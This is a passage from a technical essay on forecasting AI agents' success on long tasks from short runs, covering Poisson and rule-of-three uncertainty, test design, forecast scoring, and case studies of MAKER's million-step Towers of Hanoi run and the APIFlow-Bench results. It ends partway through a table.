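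The forecast of 50% success at 200 steps rests on only five final failures. The standard way to express the uncertainty in such a small count is to treat it as Poisson, the distribution for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* (Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) explains how to calculate the 95% range this way for relapses of neurological diseases. Applied to the five failures, the lower limit is the average count at which five or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the average at which five or fewer would have a 2.5% chance.

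For five events, the range is 1.6 to 11.7, according to the table in McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*. The example has 100 in-error steps, so *b* could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.7%. (This is marginally wider than the interval given earlier, which treated each in-error step as a separate trial.) Holding *q* and *r* at their measured values, the chance of not having failed is:

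| Length of the task | If *b* = 1.6% | If *b* = 5% | If *b* = 11.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 200 steps | 80% | 54% | 30% |
| 1,000 steps | 32% | 4% | 0.2% |

At 20 steps, the uncertainty in *b* hardly affects the forecast. At 200 steps, that uncertainty alone gives a range of 30% to 80% for the forecast and 28% to 74% for the share on track. At 1,000 steps, the highest forecast is about 150 times the lowest. The range widens because a small difference in hazard applies at every step. The gap in percentage points must eventually narrow, since all the forecasts approach zero, but the ratio between them keeps growing.

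Uncertainty in *q* and *r* widens the range a little further. To include the uncertainty in all three rates, a forecaster can resample whole runs with the bootstrap described earlier, calculate the 200-step forecast from each new sample, and report the spread of the forecasts. Separate intervals for each rate would not show how these uncertainties combine.

More short runs narrow the range. Akaishi and colleagues warn that the method requires the relapse rate to be the same across patients, constant over time and unaffected by earlier relapses. For agents, this means that tasks must be equally risky and earlier errors must leave no lasting effect. If failures cluster in a few hard tasks, the uncertainty is larger than the Poisson range.

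### When no run has failed

If none of the 100 short runs ends in a final failure, the estimate of *b* is zero, and the chain forecasts 93% success at any length. Every bootstrap estimate of *b* is also zero, because the resampled collections contain no failures either. The smoothing used in TraceToChain would set *b* to about 1% and give an 87% chance of not having failed by step 200, but the failures in that forecast come entirely from the one failure that the smoothing added.

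Medical researchers use the "rule of three" in this situation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n* for *n* above 30. The limit is the probability *p* that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no complications, so setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

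If the example's 100 in-error steps had contained no final failures, *b* could still be as high as 3%. With the same *q* and *r*, that would leave 67% of runs not failed at 200 steps and 13% at 1,000. McMaster University's table gives a higher limit of 3.7 events because it uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% range, which allows only a 2.5% chance of seeing no events. With *b* at 3.7%, the share of runs not failed at 200 steps would drop to 62%.

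So the forecaster may say that at least about two-thirds of the runs should survive 200 steps, provided that the rates stay constant and the other two rates are accurate. Seeing zero failures does not justify saying that the agent never fails for good, or that its success will level off. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drugs, and recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was and how many patients it covered for how long. For agents, the equivalent questions are how reliably annotators recognise a final failure and how many in-error steps they have seen, since steps taken while the agent is on track contain no information about *b*.

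Showing high reliability this way takes a lot of data. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs survive 200 steps, the forecaster would need to observe about 400 in-error steps without a final failure. The example has one in-error step per run, so this would take 400 short runs, or 8,000 steps. About 30 runs of 200 steps without a final failure would support the same claim in 6,000 steps, and the forecaster wouldn't have to assume that the rates stay constant after step 20.

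## Setting up and scoring a test on longer tasks

Sociologists tested Markov forecasts against longer records decades before AI agents existed. In 1955, Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy used quarterly social security records to study how American workers moved between industries. *Some Methodological Issues in the Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys* (Singer and Spilerman, 1976) describes their test. For the workers in each industry, they calculated the share in each industry three months later, then averaged these quarterly figures into one matrix. They raised the matrix to the 4th, 8th and 11th powers to forecast where workers would be after 4, 8 and 11 quarters, and compared the forecasts with where the workers actually were. At all three lengths, more workers were in their original industry than forecast, and the gap grew with the length.

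Blumen and colleagues suggested that the matrix mixed "stayers", who never change industry, with "movers", who follow a Markov chain. If the diagonal matrix *S* holds the share of stayers in each industry and *M* is the movers' quarterly matrix, the forecast for *k* quarters is *S* + (*I* − *S*)*M*^*k*. Suppose that half of an industry's workers are stayers and that a fifth of the remaining movers leave for good each quarter. After one quarter, 90% of the workers are still there. A single chain fitted to that figure predicts that 66% will remain after four quarters and 31% after eleven, but 70% and 54% actually do. In a forecast for agents, tasks on which the agent never fails would correspond to the stayers.

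The comparison can show that a chain is wrong without showing why. *Extensions of the Mover-Stayer Model* (Spilerman, 1970) reports that changing rates were generally not the cause, because the same gap appeared when a researcher multiplied matrices measured separately for each period. But Singer and Spilerman list other models that would also produce the gap, including one in which people become less likely to leave the longer they stay. *The Mover-Stayer Model* (Davies and Crouchley, 1986) found that the mover-stayer formula can fit well even when the population isn't really divided into two types.

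A short extrapolation is a weak test because the gap grows with length. Spilerman wrote in *The Analysis of Mobility Processes by the Introduction of Independent Variables* that a Markov chain will reproduce most social processes "reasonably well for a few time periods" even when its assumptions are false. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies the same matrix check to the recurring states in language models' reasoning. For reasoning models, the square of the one-step matrix matched the observed two-step moves much better than it did in shuffled sequences. This supports using a chain over two steps, but a slow drift could still make a forecast over 200 steps badly wrong.

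A forecaster also has to divide the data by length, rather than at random, as in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, or by date, as in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026). The second paper uses records of a business process, fitting a simulated agent to the first 80% of cases and testing it on the last 20%. In one setting, it forecast that 67.5% of the steps the agent took without human help would be correct, and 63.7% were. This shows that the forecast carries over to later cases, but later cases aren't necessarily longer.

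A test of forecasts for long tasks has to keep the long-task results out of the fitting. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks of up to 32 steps and compared how well three curves fit the results. Exponential decline fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the comparison included the long-task results, so it doesn't show that they could have been predicted from the short tasks. Mittal has published all 10,664 run records, so others could refit the curves to the shortest tasks and score their predictions on the longest.

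### Building the longer tasks

Nested tasks give the cleanest comparison between task lengths. The designer takes a long task with several checkpoints, where a program can check the state of the work, and ends one version of the task at each checkpoint. The 20-step version is then the first half of the 40-step version. The later parts may be harder in themselves, though, which would look like the agent getting worse as tasks get longer. If the parts can go in any order, shuffling them between runs removes this problem.

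Another solution is to sample steps from the whole length of the long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this on a puzzle with a known correct move at every step, and used the result to estimate the success rate and cost before any large run. The error rate per step stayed almost the same as the puzzle grew. However, every sampled step started from a correct position, so this method can show whether later steps are harder, but it can't measure recovery or the effect of earlier mistakes.

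In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight such actions. They lengthen tasks either by inserting necessary steps into an existing task, such as extra permission checks on a computer or extra filters in a database query, or by joining separate tasks into one. Joining tasks also adds steps. For example, a robot that has stacked some cubes may need to check that they are still standing before it starts the next job. A forecast that multiplies the separate tasks' success rates leaves out these added steps and will be too high if they carry much risk.

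A joined task may also be shorter than it looks if the agent can skip straight to the last part. *APIFlow-Bench* guards against this with two automatic checks. A reference solution to the whole chain must pass, and a solution to the last part alone must fail wherever a later part depends on an earlier one.

The model version, surrounding software, tools, instructions and grading should be the same at every length. Grading can easily differ by mistake. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the agent must give a correct final answer for each segment it attempts separately, but only one for a whole chain (some earlier results also count toward the grade). Multiplying the separate success rates for 20 segments therefore counts the risk of a wrong final answer 20 times, although the agent faces that risk only once in the chain.

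The turn budget should grow in proportion to task length. If an agent has up to 40 turns for a task that needs 20, it should have up to 400 for one that needs 200, or the test will measure the limit instead of the agent. A step must also mean the same thing on short and long tasks. Singer and Spilerman warn that whether data fit a chain can depend on the unit of time, and a quarter of a year is an arbitrary unit for measuring job changes. An agent's turn is a more natural unit, but only if the software doesn't let the agent combine five commands into one turn on the long tasks.

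If the long tasks are of a different kind from the short ones, the result is impossible to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple. If a forecast for Vending-Bench based on error rates from short programming tasks was wrong, the cause could be the length or the change of subject. A correct forecast would be just as hard to interpret, because an easier subject could have offset a rise in the error rate with length.

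### Rival forecasts and test lengths

A roughly correct forecast of 50% success is only impressive if other reasonable forecasts were wrong. The test should therefore compare the chain's forecast with both product forecasts from the running example, a forecast in which the hazard falls during a run, and a forecast that success does not change with task length. For the falling hazard, the table uses the curve 0.88^√(*N*/20), which starts from the same 88% success at 20 steps. The square root is an arbitrary choice for illustration. In a real test, the forecaster would estimate the exponent from when failures occur in the short runs, or fix it in advance.

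| Forecast | 40 steps | 80 steps | 160 steps | 320 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state chain | 83% | 73% | 57% | 34% | 202 steps |
| Product of steps, 0.98^*N* | 45% | 20% | 4% | 0.2% | 34 steps |
| Product of 20-step blocks, 0.88^(*N*/20) | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 108 steps |
| Falling hazard, 0.88^√(*N*/20) | 83% | 77% | 70% | 60% | 588 steps |
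| No change with length | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | Never |

For the product of steps, the length in the last column is ln *s*/ln *p*, where *s* is the target success rate and *p* is the chance of getting one step right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to show that the achievable length grows sharply as *p* approaches one.

These lengths are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the length of the short tasks. At 40 steps, no test of practical size could distinguish the chain from the falling-hazard curve, but at 320 steps they are 26 percentage points apart. Much longer tasks are useless for some comparisons. At 2,000 steps, for example, the chain and product forecasts are both below 1%, so a string of failures would be consistent with either. Testing several lengths also shows whether a forecast's error grows gradually or appears suddenly as tasks get longer.

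Before starting the long runs, the forecaster should write down the forecast for each length, its range and the exact calculation, because a verbal description of the calculation can be ambiguous. For example, Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but 0.61^8 is only 2%. The projections may be averages of separate forecasts for each model and task, which would be much higher than a single forecast calculated from the average reliability.

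The written plan also needs a rule for excluding broken tasks. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the success rate on 20-segment chains is 74% without the chains that none of the 19 models solved, and 61% with them. Excluding those chains is defensible because their instructions may omit something the grader requires, but the chains may also just be very hard. A forecaster who decides whether to exclude them after seeing the results can choose whichever figure is closer to the forecast.

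### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. If the forecast is a 28% chance of success and the run succeeds, the Brier score is (1 − 0.28)² = 0.52 and the logarithmic score is −ln 0.28 = 1.27. If the run fails, the scores are 0.28² = 0.08 and −ln 0.72 = 0.33.

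Suppose that the agent succeeds in 18 of 40 runs of 200 steps, or 45%. The average scores are:

| Forecast at 200 steps | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Observed minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state chain, 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | −5 points |
| Product of blocks, 28% | 0.276 | 0.75 | +17 points |
| Falling hazard, 67% | 0.296 | 0.79 | −22 points |
| No change, 88% | 0.432 | 1.22 | −43 points |
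| Product of steps, 2% | 0.432 | 1.77 | +43 points |

When 45% of runs succeed, even a forecast of exactly 45% has a Brier score of 0.2475, because the outcome of any single run is still unpredictable. The rest of a forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual success rate. The minimum score changes with the success rate, so scores are comparable only between forecasts for the same task length. A forecast for 320 steps can score better than one for 160 because nearly every 320-step run fails.

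The last two forecasts get equally bad Brier scores, since both are 43 points off. The 2% forecast gets a worse logarithmic score because it gave a probability near zero to something that happened 18 times. A forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite logarithmic score after one success, so forecasters who use this score should avoid claiming certainty.

Neither score shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, so it helps to plot the last column against length. If the agent does 15 points worse than forecast at every length from 40 steps up, the likely cause is a difference in grading or difficulty between the short and long tasks. A gap that starts near zero and widens suggests a cause that builds up with length. Singer and Spilerman consider errors that follow a pattern like this the best clue to what a model leaves out.

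Software engineers needed similar tests in the 1980s for models that predicted when a program would next fail from the times of its past failures. Different models could give very different predictions for the same program. *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) describes ways to judge which predictions to trust for a particular program, rather than which model is best in general.

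One is the *prequential likelihood*. The engineer uses a model to predict each failure time from the earlier ones only, then multiplies together the probability densities the model gave to the actual times. The ratio of two models' products measures the strength of the evidence for one over the other. For an agent's successes and failures, the logarithm of the product is minus the sum of the logarithmic scores. In the example, the results are 11 times as probable under the chain's 50% forecast as under the 28% forecast, if the 40 runs are independent.

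The other is the *u-plot*, which checks timing. For each failure, the engineer calculates *u*, the predicted chance of a failure by that time or earlier. If the predictions are right, the values of *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a plot of the share of values below each level follows the diagonal. The chain in the example predicts that 16% of runs will have failed for good by step 60, so a run that fails there has *u* = 0.16. Out of 40 runs, six or seven should have failed by then. If 12 have, the curve is above the diagonal at that point, and the forecast was too optimistic. For a 200-step test, the curve stops at 0.46, the predicted share of runs that fail for good by the end. A u-plot can reveal early failures that the final success rate does not show, but annotators have to identify the step at which each run failed for good.

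### How many runs the test needs

With 40 independent runs of 200 steps, the chain's forecast implies about 20 successes, and the product of blocks implies about 11. Suppose the forecaster favours the chain if at least 16 runs succeed. This rule picks the wrong forecast 8% of the time if the true success rate is 50%, and 7% of the time if it is 28%. The usual statistical standard of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires a similar number of runs, 35 to 40.

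Distinguishing the chain from the falling-hazard curve would take about 70 runs at 200 steps but only about 30 at 320 steps, where their predictions are further apart. The longer runs would also take fewer steps in total, about 9,000 instead of 14,000. The usual error bars are misleading when few runs succeed. With zero successes in 20 runs, they would have zero width, while the Wilson interval, which Mittal uses, would range from 0% to 16%.

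The test needs more runs if several use the same task, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. The correlation ρ between runs on one task measures this. If *p* is the average success rate, two runs on the same task both succeed with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), so the forecaster can estimate ρ from repeated short runs. With *m* runs per task, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many runs as it would with one run per task. If ρ is 0.3 and each task gets four runs, the 40 runs become 76, spread over 19 tasks. If ρ is 1, repeating a task adds no information, and the test needs 40 different tasks.

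*APIFlow-Bench* illustrates how large this effect can be. Each model made 55 runs on the longest chains, five in each of 11 simulated business environments. Treating these runs as independent would have made the uncertainty interval roughly half as wide as it should be. Since halving an interval takes four times the data, the 55 runs gave only about as much information as 14 independent ones.

The researchers resampled whole environments to get the correct interval. For agents' tasks in general, the bootstrap described earlier should draw whole tasks instead of single runs and keep every run of each task it draws. The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated success rates. All the lengths of a nested task should stay together because they share the same opening. METR similarly keeps families of related tasks together when it tests its curves on held-out data. Calculating the difference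 between two forecasts' scores in each resample shows whether one is reliably better. Even with this method, the interval is rough when there are only ten or so tasks.

These numbers treat the forecasts as exact, although they come from a limited number of short runs. In the example, uncertainty about the loss rate alone means the chain's forecast at 200 steps could be anywhere from 28% to 74%. Allowing also for chance in 40 long runs, any observed success rate from about 22% to 78% would be compatible with the chain. The chain could hardly fail a test with that range, so passing would be little evidence that it is accurate. The product of blocks is no more precise, since the sampling error in the 88% gives it a range of 13% to 56%.

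More short runs would fix this. With 400 instead of 100 and the same rates, the ranges shrink to 39–62% for the chain and 19–40% for the product of blocks, so they hardly overlap. The 400 short runs take 8,000 steps, as many as the 40 long runs, so a forecaster with a fixed budget of steps should expect to use about half of it on short tasks.

### Revising a forecast after the long runs

Suppose that only 35% of the 200-step runs succeed instead of the 50% forecast. Raising the loss rate *b* from 5% to 9% would lower the chain's forecast to 35%. That may be the right correction if the annotators missed some final failures in the short runs. But the forecaster can't test the revised chain on the same 200-step runs, because the new rate was chosen to match them. Many other changes would match them equally well, such as an error rate that rises during the run.

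However, the revised chain predicts 19% success at 320 steps, compared with 34% for the original, so runs of that length can test it. Prequential scoring follows the same rule. The forecaster may refit the model after every result, as long as each prediction is scored only on results that came after it. In a test at several lengths, this means predicting success at 80 steps from all results up to 40 steps, then at 160 from all results up to 80. The forecaster should still score the original forecast at every length, because each refitted forecast extrapolates only by a factor of two.

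## Tests in which long runs matched or beat the forecast

In November 2025, a system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how MAKER's builders, at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, first measured a model's error rate on a sample of single moves and calculated what a perfect run would require.

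### Forecasting a million moves

MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rule for choosing a move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* estimates that GPT-4.1 mini got 0.22% of moves wrong when tested on moves drawn at random from the puzzle. At that rate, a full run would contain about 2,300 errors, and the product forecast gives a practically zero chance of a perfect run.

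MAKER therefore takes a vote on each move. It repeats the call until one reply is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a call gives the correct reply with probability *p* and that all wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case. The correct reply's lead then goes up or down by one with each vote, like the winnings of a gambler who plays until reaching a target or going broke. The correct reply wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the forecast for the whole puzzle:

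| Lead needed to win the vote | Chance that a wrong move wins | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (the first reply wins) | 1 in 455 | 2,300 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 206,000 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 93 million | 0.01 | 98.9% |

The researchers wanted at least a 95% chance of success, so with GPT-4.1 mini they required a lead of three votes, which takes slightly more than three calls per move. They forecast a cost of $3,500. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B made errors 16 times as often and needed a lead of six votes, but its forecast cost was only $1,700 because each call was much cheaper. They chose GPT-4.1 mini because its provider's service was more reliable.

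All 1,048,575 moves were correct. After the third vote, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. The paper reports that the run was as efficient as expected, but does not give its total cost.

One perfect run is weak evidence for a forecast of 98.9%, since it would be unsurprising even if the true chance of success were 50%. The individual moves provide more evidence because, by the rule of three, a million moves without an error put the error rate after voting below about 3 in a million. Confirming the predicted rate of about 1 in 100 million would take hundreds of such runs.

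### Why the errors were nearly independent

MAKER's design makes a constant error rate plausible. No prompt contains the history of the run, so the call for move 900,000 looks much like the call for move 9, and a confused reply can't affect later ones. Because a single wrong move ruins the run, the forecast depends only on the error rate from correct positions, which the sample measured. In the three-state model, a wrong vote is an error that later votes can correct, and a wrong move that wins the vote is a final failure.

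Voting also depends on small steps. If each call made 5,000 moves, several calls would have to produce the same 5,000 correct moves, and the cost would be about 40,000 times as high under the paper's formula.

The errors were not fully independent, however. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong both times, as independence would predict. But the full puzzle contained some unusually hard moves that the sample could easily miss. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves of the full puzzle. The actual number was much higher when very long and badly formatted replies were included. MAKER discards such replies and calls the model again, which removed many of these double errors.

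One move took 18 votes before the correct reply was three ahead, so at least eight votes must have been wrong. That would practically never happen at an error rate of 0.22%. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the wrong replies came from taking the first disk listed as the top one.

A few more moves like this could have ruined the run without noticeably changing the average error rate. Ten moves with a 40% error rate would lower the forecast from 99% to about 7% but raise the average by only 0.0004 percentage points.

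Extra votes may not help if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of voters. For a simple majority vote, this rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*)/√ρ), where *e* is one voter's error rate, ρ is the correlation between voters and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *e* at 0.22% and ρ at 0.5, about 3 decisions in 100,000 would still be wrong, or about 30 moves in the puzzle. If ρ is zero, the error rate falls to zero as the number of voters grows.

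MAKER shows that a forecast from single steps can hold for a million steps if the designers make the steps nearly uniform and independent. This result applies only narrowly to agents in general. The researchers sampled moves from the full-length puzzle, so they did not have to assume that long tasks resemble short ones. They also supplied the strategy. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the achievement as executing a known plan and leaves planning to future work. An agent writing a large program has to work out the steps itself, and it often needs to know what it did earlier.

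### Chains of up to 20 subtasks

Agents in *APIFlow-Bench* keep their earlier steps in context, and their long runs did much better than the product forecast. The company Postman released the test in July 2026 and published the paper in August. The test has 13 simulated worlds, each with its own API (a set of requests that a program accepts from other programs). In one subtask, a request for a measuring station's current reading fails because the access token has expired. The agent has to get a new token, repeat the request, and return the reading with its reference number. A program checks that the agent obtained the value through the right requests and that the final answer has every required field.

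The test has 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks. Nineteen models attempted each task five times, a total of 44,362 runs. The researchers calculated the product forecast separately for each model and world, so average differences between models or worlds could not create a gap between forecast and observed success. The forecast matched the observed success rate of 84% for chains of two subtasks, but for chains of 20 the forecast was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. That observed rate corresponds to a 1.5% risk of failure per subtask, about a third of the risk implied by the forecast.

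A cruder version of the forecast, which raises a model's average success on single subtasks to the 20th power, shows how wrong it can be for individual models:

| Model | Success on single subtasks | Forecast for 20 subtasks | Observed for 20 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.5% | 49% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 44% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 35% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 76.7% | 0.5% | 43.6% |

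The observed rates cover all eleven 20-subtask chains, including two that no model solved. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5's success rate is 46% to 91%, so the forecast of 35% looks too low even with only eleven chains. The forecast for GPT-5.4 mini was equivalent to one success in 200 runs, but the model succeeded in 24 of 55.

### How long the chains really are

A chain of 20 subtasks is much less work than 20 separate tasks. Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* gives each model's average number of tool calls per run, where a tool call is one action such as sending a request. Averaged over the 19 models, the figures are:

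| Tasks | Calls per run, all models | Calls per run, GPT-5.5 | Success, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single subtasks, medium difficulty | 14.2 | 13.8 | 92% |
| Single subtasks, hard | 13.6 | 14.1 | 93% |
| Chains of 10 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 71% |
| Chains of 20 | 16.0 | 21.7 | 61% |

Twenty single subtasks of medium or high difficulty would take about 280 calls, but a chain of 20 took 16. Successful runs, which exclude the two unsolved chains, took a median of 14. According to the launch post for *APIFlow-Bench*, the agent receives one instruction that compresses the whole chain into a single goal, rather than 20 instructions to carry out in turn. The agent can skip earlier subtasks that the goal doesn't depend on, and the designers deliberately made few subtasks depend on each other. This feature of the benchmark probably accounts for much of the gap.

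The result also depends on the unit of length. A rough product forecast based on calls, which rose from about 14 to 16, would put success at about 91%, and the agents fell well short of that. In Postman's results for chains of 10, the agents made slightly fewer calls than on single subtasks but succeeded 22 percentage points less often, so something other than the number of calls made the chains harder.

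### Grading and correlated failures

The benchmark also grades a whole chain on only some of the checks it applies to the 20 single subtasks, while the product forecast includes the risk of failing each check. The researchers name this as one likely cause of the gap but do not measure how much of the gap it explains. Since they have published all the transcripts, others could recalculate the forecast without the omitted checks.

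Chains of different lengths also end with different subtasks, so a short chain can end with an unusually hard one. Chains of five succeeded about 90% of the time across all 13 worlds, more often than chains of two did in the nine worlds used for the comparison. The close agreement between forecast and result at length two is therefore weak evidence that the product forecast works for short chains.

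As another explanation, the researchers suggest that a model that can handle the early subtasks in a world can usually handle the later ones too, so failures cluster. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of two subtasks 90% of the time. It completes both in 81% of runs if the failures are independent, in 90% if they always happen in the same runs, and in 80% if they never do. Dependence can therefore raise or lower the success rate. With 20 subtasks at the average rate implied by the forecast, the agent could complete all of them in anywhere from about 14% to 96% of runs.

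*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that positively correlated errors make success on long tasks lower than the product forecast. It correctly calculates that correlation increases the variance in the number of errors per run. But if the average number stays the same, a larger variance usually means that fewer runs contain errors. For two steps with error rate ε, the chance of no error is (1 − ε)² plus the covariance of the errors, so a positive correlation raises it. Long runs can still fall below the forecast for other reasons, such as an error rate that rises during the run.

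### Where the failures happened

The failures were concentrated in a few worlds. The success rates in the paper imply this breakdown for chains of 20:

| Worlds | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Seven worlds | 665 | 92% |
| One world, mainly about authentication | 95 | 18% |
| One other world | 95 | 4% |
| Two worlds that no model solved | 190 | 0% |

In seven worlds, agents did about as well on 20-subtask chains as on single subtasks in general (93%). The 74% average leaves out the two unsolved worlds and isn't close to the success rate in any of the other nine. A forecast near the overall 41% would have been far too low for the seven worlds and far too high for the other four. In other tests too, such differences between tasks can make a forecast from average rates too low, which matters when working out why a forecast missed.

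The most quoted finding about the failures is that agents often brought the simulated system to the correct state but gave an answer that the grader rejected. Leaving out the two unsolved worlds, this happened in 169 of the 219 failed runs (77%). But 167 of the 169 cases came from two of the remaining worlds, and in one of these, 90 of the 95 runs failed this way. When 19 different models fail at the same point, the task or its grading is as likely a cause as a general tendency of agents to lose track of the task at the end of long work, which is how the launch post describes these failures.

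Some of these answers may have been acceptable. A language model also graded 935 of the 20-subtask runs, although its verdicts did not affect the scores. Its verdict differed from the main grader's on 202 runs, and in 198 of those it rated a failed answer as defensible. Its grading may have been too lenient, since a user who asked for a reference number and didn't get one has reason to complain. The failed answers reflect the agents' behavior, but the 77% depends heavily on which worlds the benchmark contains.

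### Including the unsolved chains

Including the two unsolved worlds lowers observed success on chains of 20 from 74% to 61%. In these worlds, the grader checks intermediate steps that the compressed instruction does not mention. A reference solution passes, so the tasks are possible, though they may be too hard for current models.

The product forecast is still too low on average. If its value for the two unsolved worlds was close to the 41% average for the others, the gap shrinks from 33 percentage points to about 20. Even a forecast of 100% for both would raise the overall forecast only to 52%, below the observed 61%. However, the unsolved worlds show that agents can complete subtasks separately but never complete the chain.

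GPT-5.5's 72.7% success rate includes ten failures in the unsolved worlds. Without those runs, it succeeded in 40 of 45, or 89%, even further above its forecast of 35%.

### Independence rejected, recovery untested

The launch post attributed failures in long workflows to compounding error. The paper's results contradict the simple version of that account, in which each subtask adds an independent risk of failure. The researchers did not estimate error, recovery or loss rates or use them to make a forecast, so the results do not confirm the three-state chain either. Recovery could make long runs succeed more often than the product forecast, but so could skipped subtasks, selective grading and correlated failures.

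In 465 of the leaderboard's 1,045 runs on chains of 20, the agent received at least one error response from the API, and 70% of those runs still succeeded. This is a little evidence that agents often recover from errors that the API reports to them. But only 54% of the runs without an error response succeeded, so error responses are a poor measure of whether a run is likely to fail. This is perhaps because they are more common in the easier worlds and because an agent that returns an incomplete answer gets no error response.

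A forecaster could label the steps in the published transcripts of single subtasks, estimate the three rates and predict the results for chains. This would barely test the effect of length, because it would extend the forecast only from about 14 calls to 16. A better test would require the agent to pass all 20 subtasks in one run, which would take closer to 280 calls.

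## Tests in which long runs fell short of the forecast

Long chains in *APIFlow-Bench* did better than the product forecast, but Mittal found the opposite on a task in which the agent cannot skip any step. The agent starts at one node of a hidden chain and must reach the node a set number of hops ahead. Inspecting a node reveals only the next one, so the agent can't plan the route in advance. Each extra hop adds a necessary step much like the others, which makes the task well suited to testing extrapolation.

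Seven of the nine models completed the two-hop version every time. Squaring their success rates at 8 hops gives a product forecast for 16:

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | Forecast for 16 hops | Observed at 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 75% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 44% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4% | 7% |
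| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 0.4% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. This is a small sample, but it is enough to show a shortfall. The forecast implies 11 successes for Qwen2.5-72B at 16 hops, but the model had two. Even if its true success rate at 8 hops was only 62%, the bottom of the 95% interval, the forecast would give two or fewer successes at 16 hops only about 3% of the time. The three largest open-weight models together succeeded in 6 of 45 runs, while the forecast was 25.

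GPT-4o mini fell short earlier. It succeeded in all 15 runs at 4 hops, so its true success rate there was very probably above 82%. That implies a rate of at least 67% at 8 hops, but it succeeded in only 3 of 15 runs at that length.

A steady risk of failure per hop can't explain some of the results. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 hops than at 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is not in the table, succeeded in 20% of runs at 2 hops and 53% at 4. Chance may explain part of both results. Across the study, 21% of runs contained a turn that the software could not read as a valid action, and this became more common as tasks got longer. The models are old or small, and current ones would probably manage 16 hops. Still, perfect success at 4 hops did not reliably predict success at 16.

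### A good fit and a puzzling projection

The other three kinds of task involve keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and applying a series of edits to a short text. Exponential decline fit best in most combinations of model and task. In the other eight combinations, success stayed high until tasks reached a certain length, then dropped sharply.

An exponential curve implies a constant hazard, but Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. A constant error rate could also produce this decline, because one wrong balance makes the later ones wrong too. For example, an agent that errs at 2% of steps and never recovers would have the right balance at about 89% of steps in the first third of a 32-step run and 58% in the last third. The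 first error typically came about a third of the way through a run, which also fits a constant error rate if that rate is high enough to cause errors in nearly nine runs in ten. A rising hazard would tend to move the first error later.

The paper's projection to longer tasks has a different problem. As mentioned earlier, it is far higher than the mean reliability of 0.61 per step implies, probably because it averages separate projections for each combination of model and task. An invented mix of combinations shows that this would work. Suppose a quarter of them get 99.95% of steps right, a quarter get 95% right, and half get only 25% right. Their mean reliability is 0.61, and their average success is very close to the published projection:

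| Steps | 8 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
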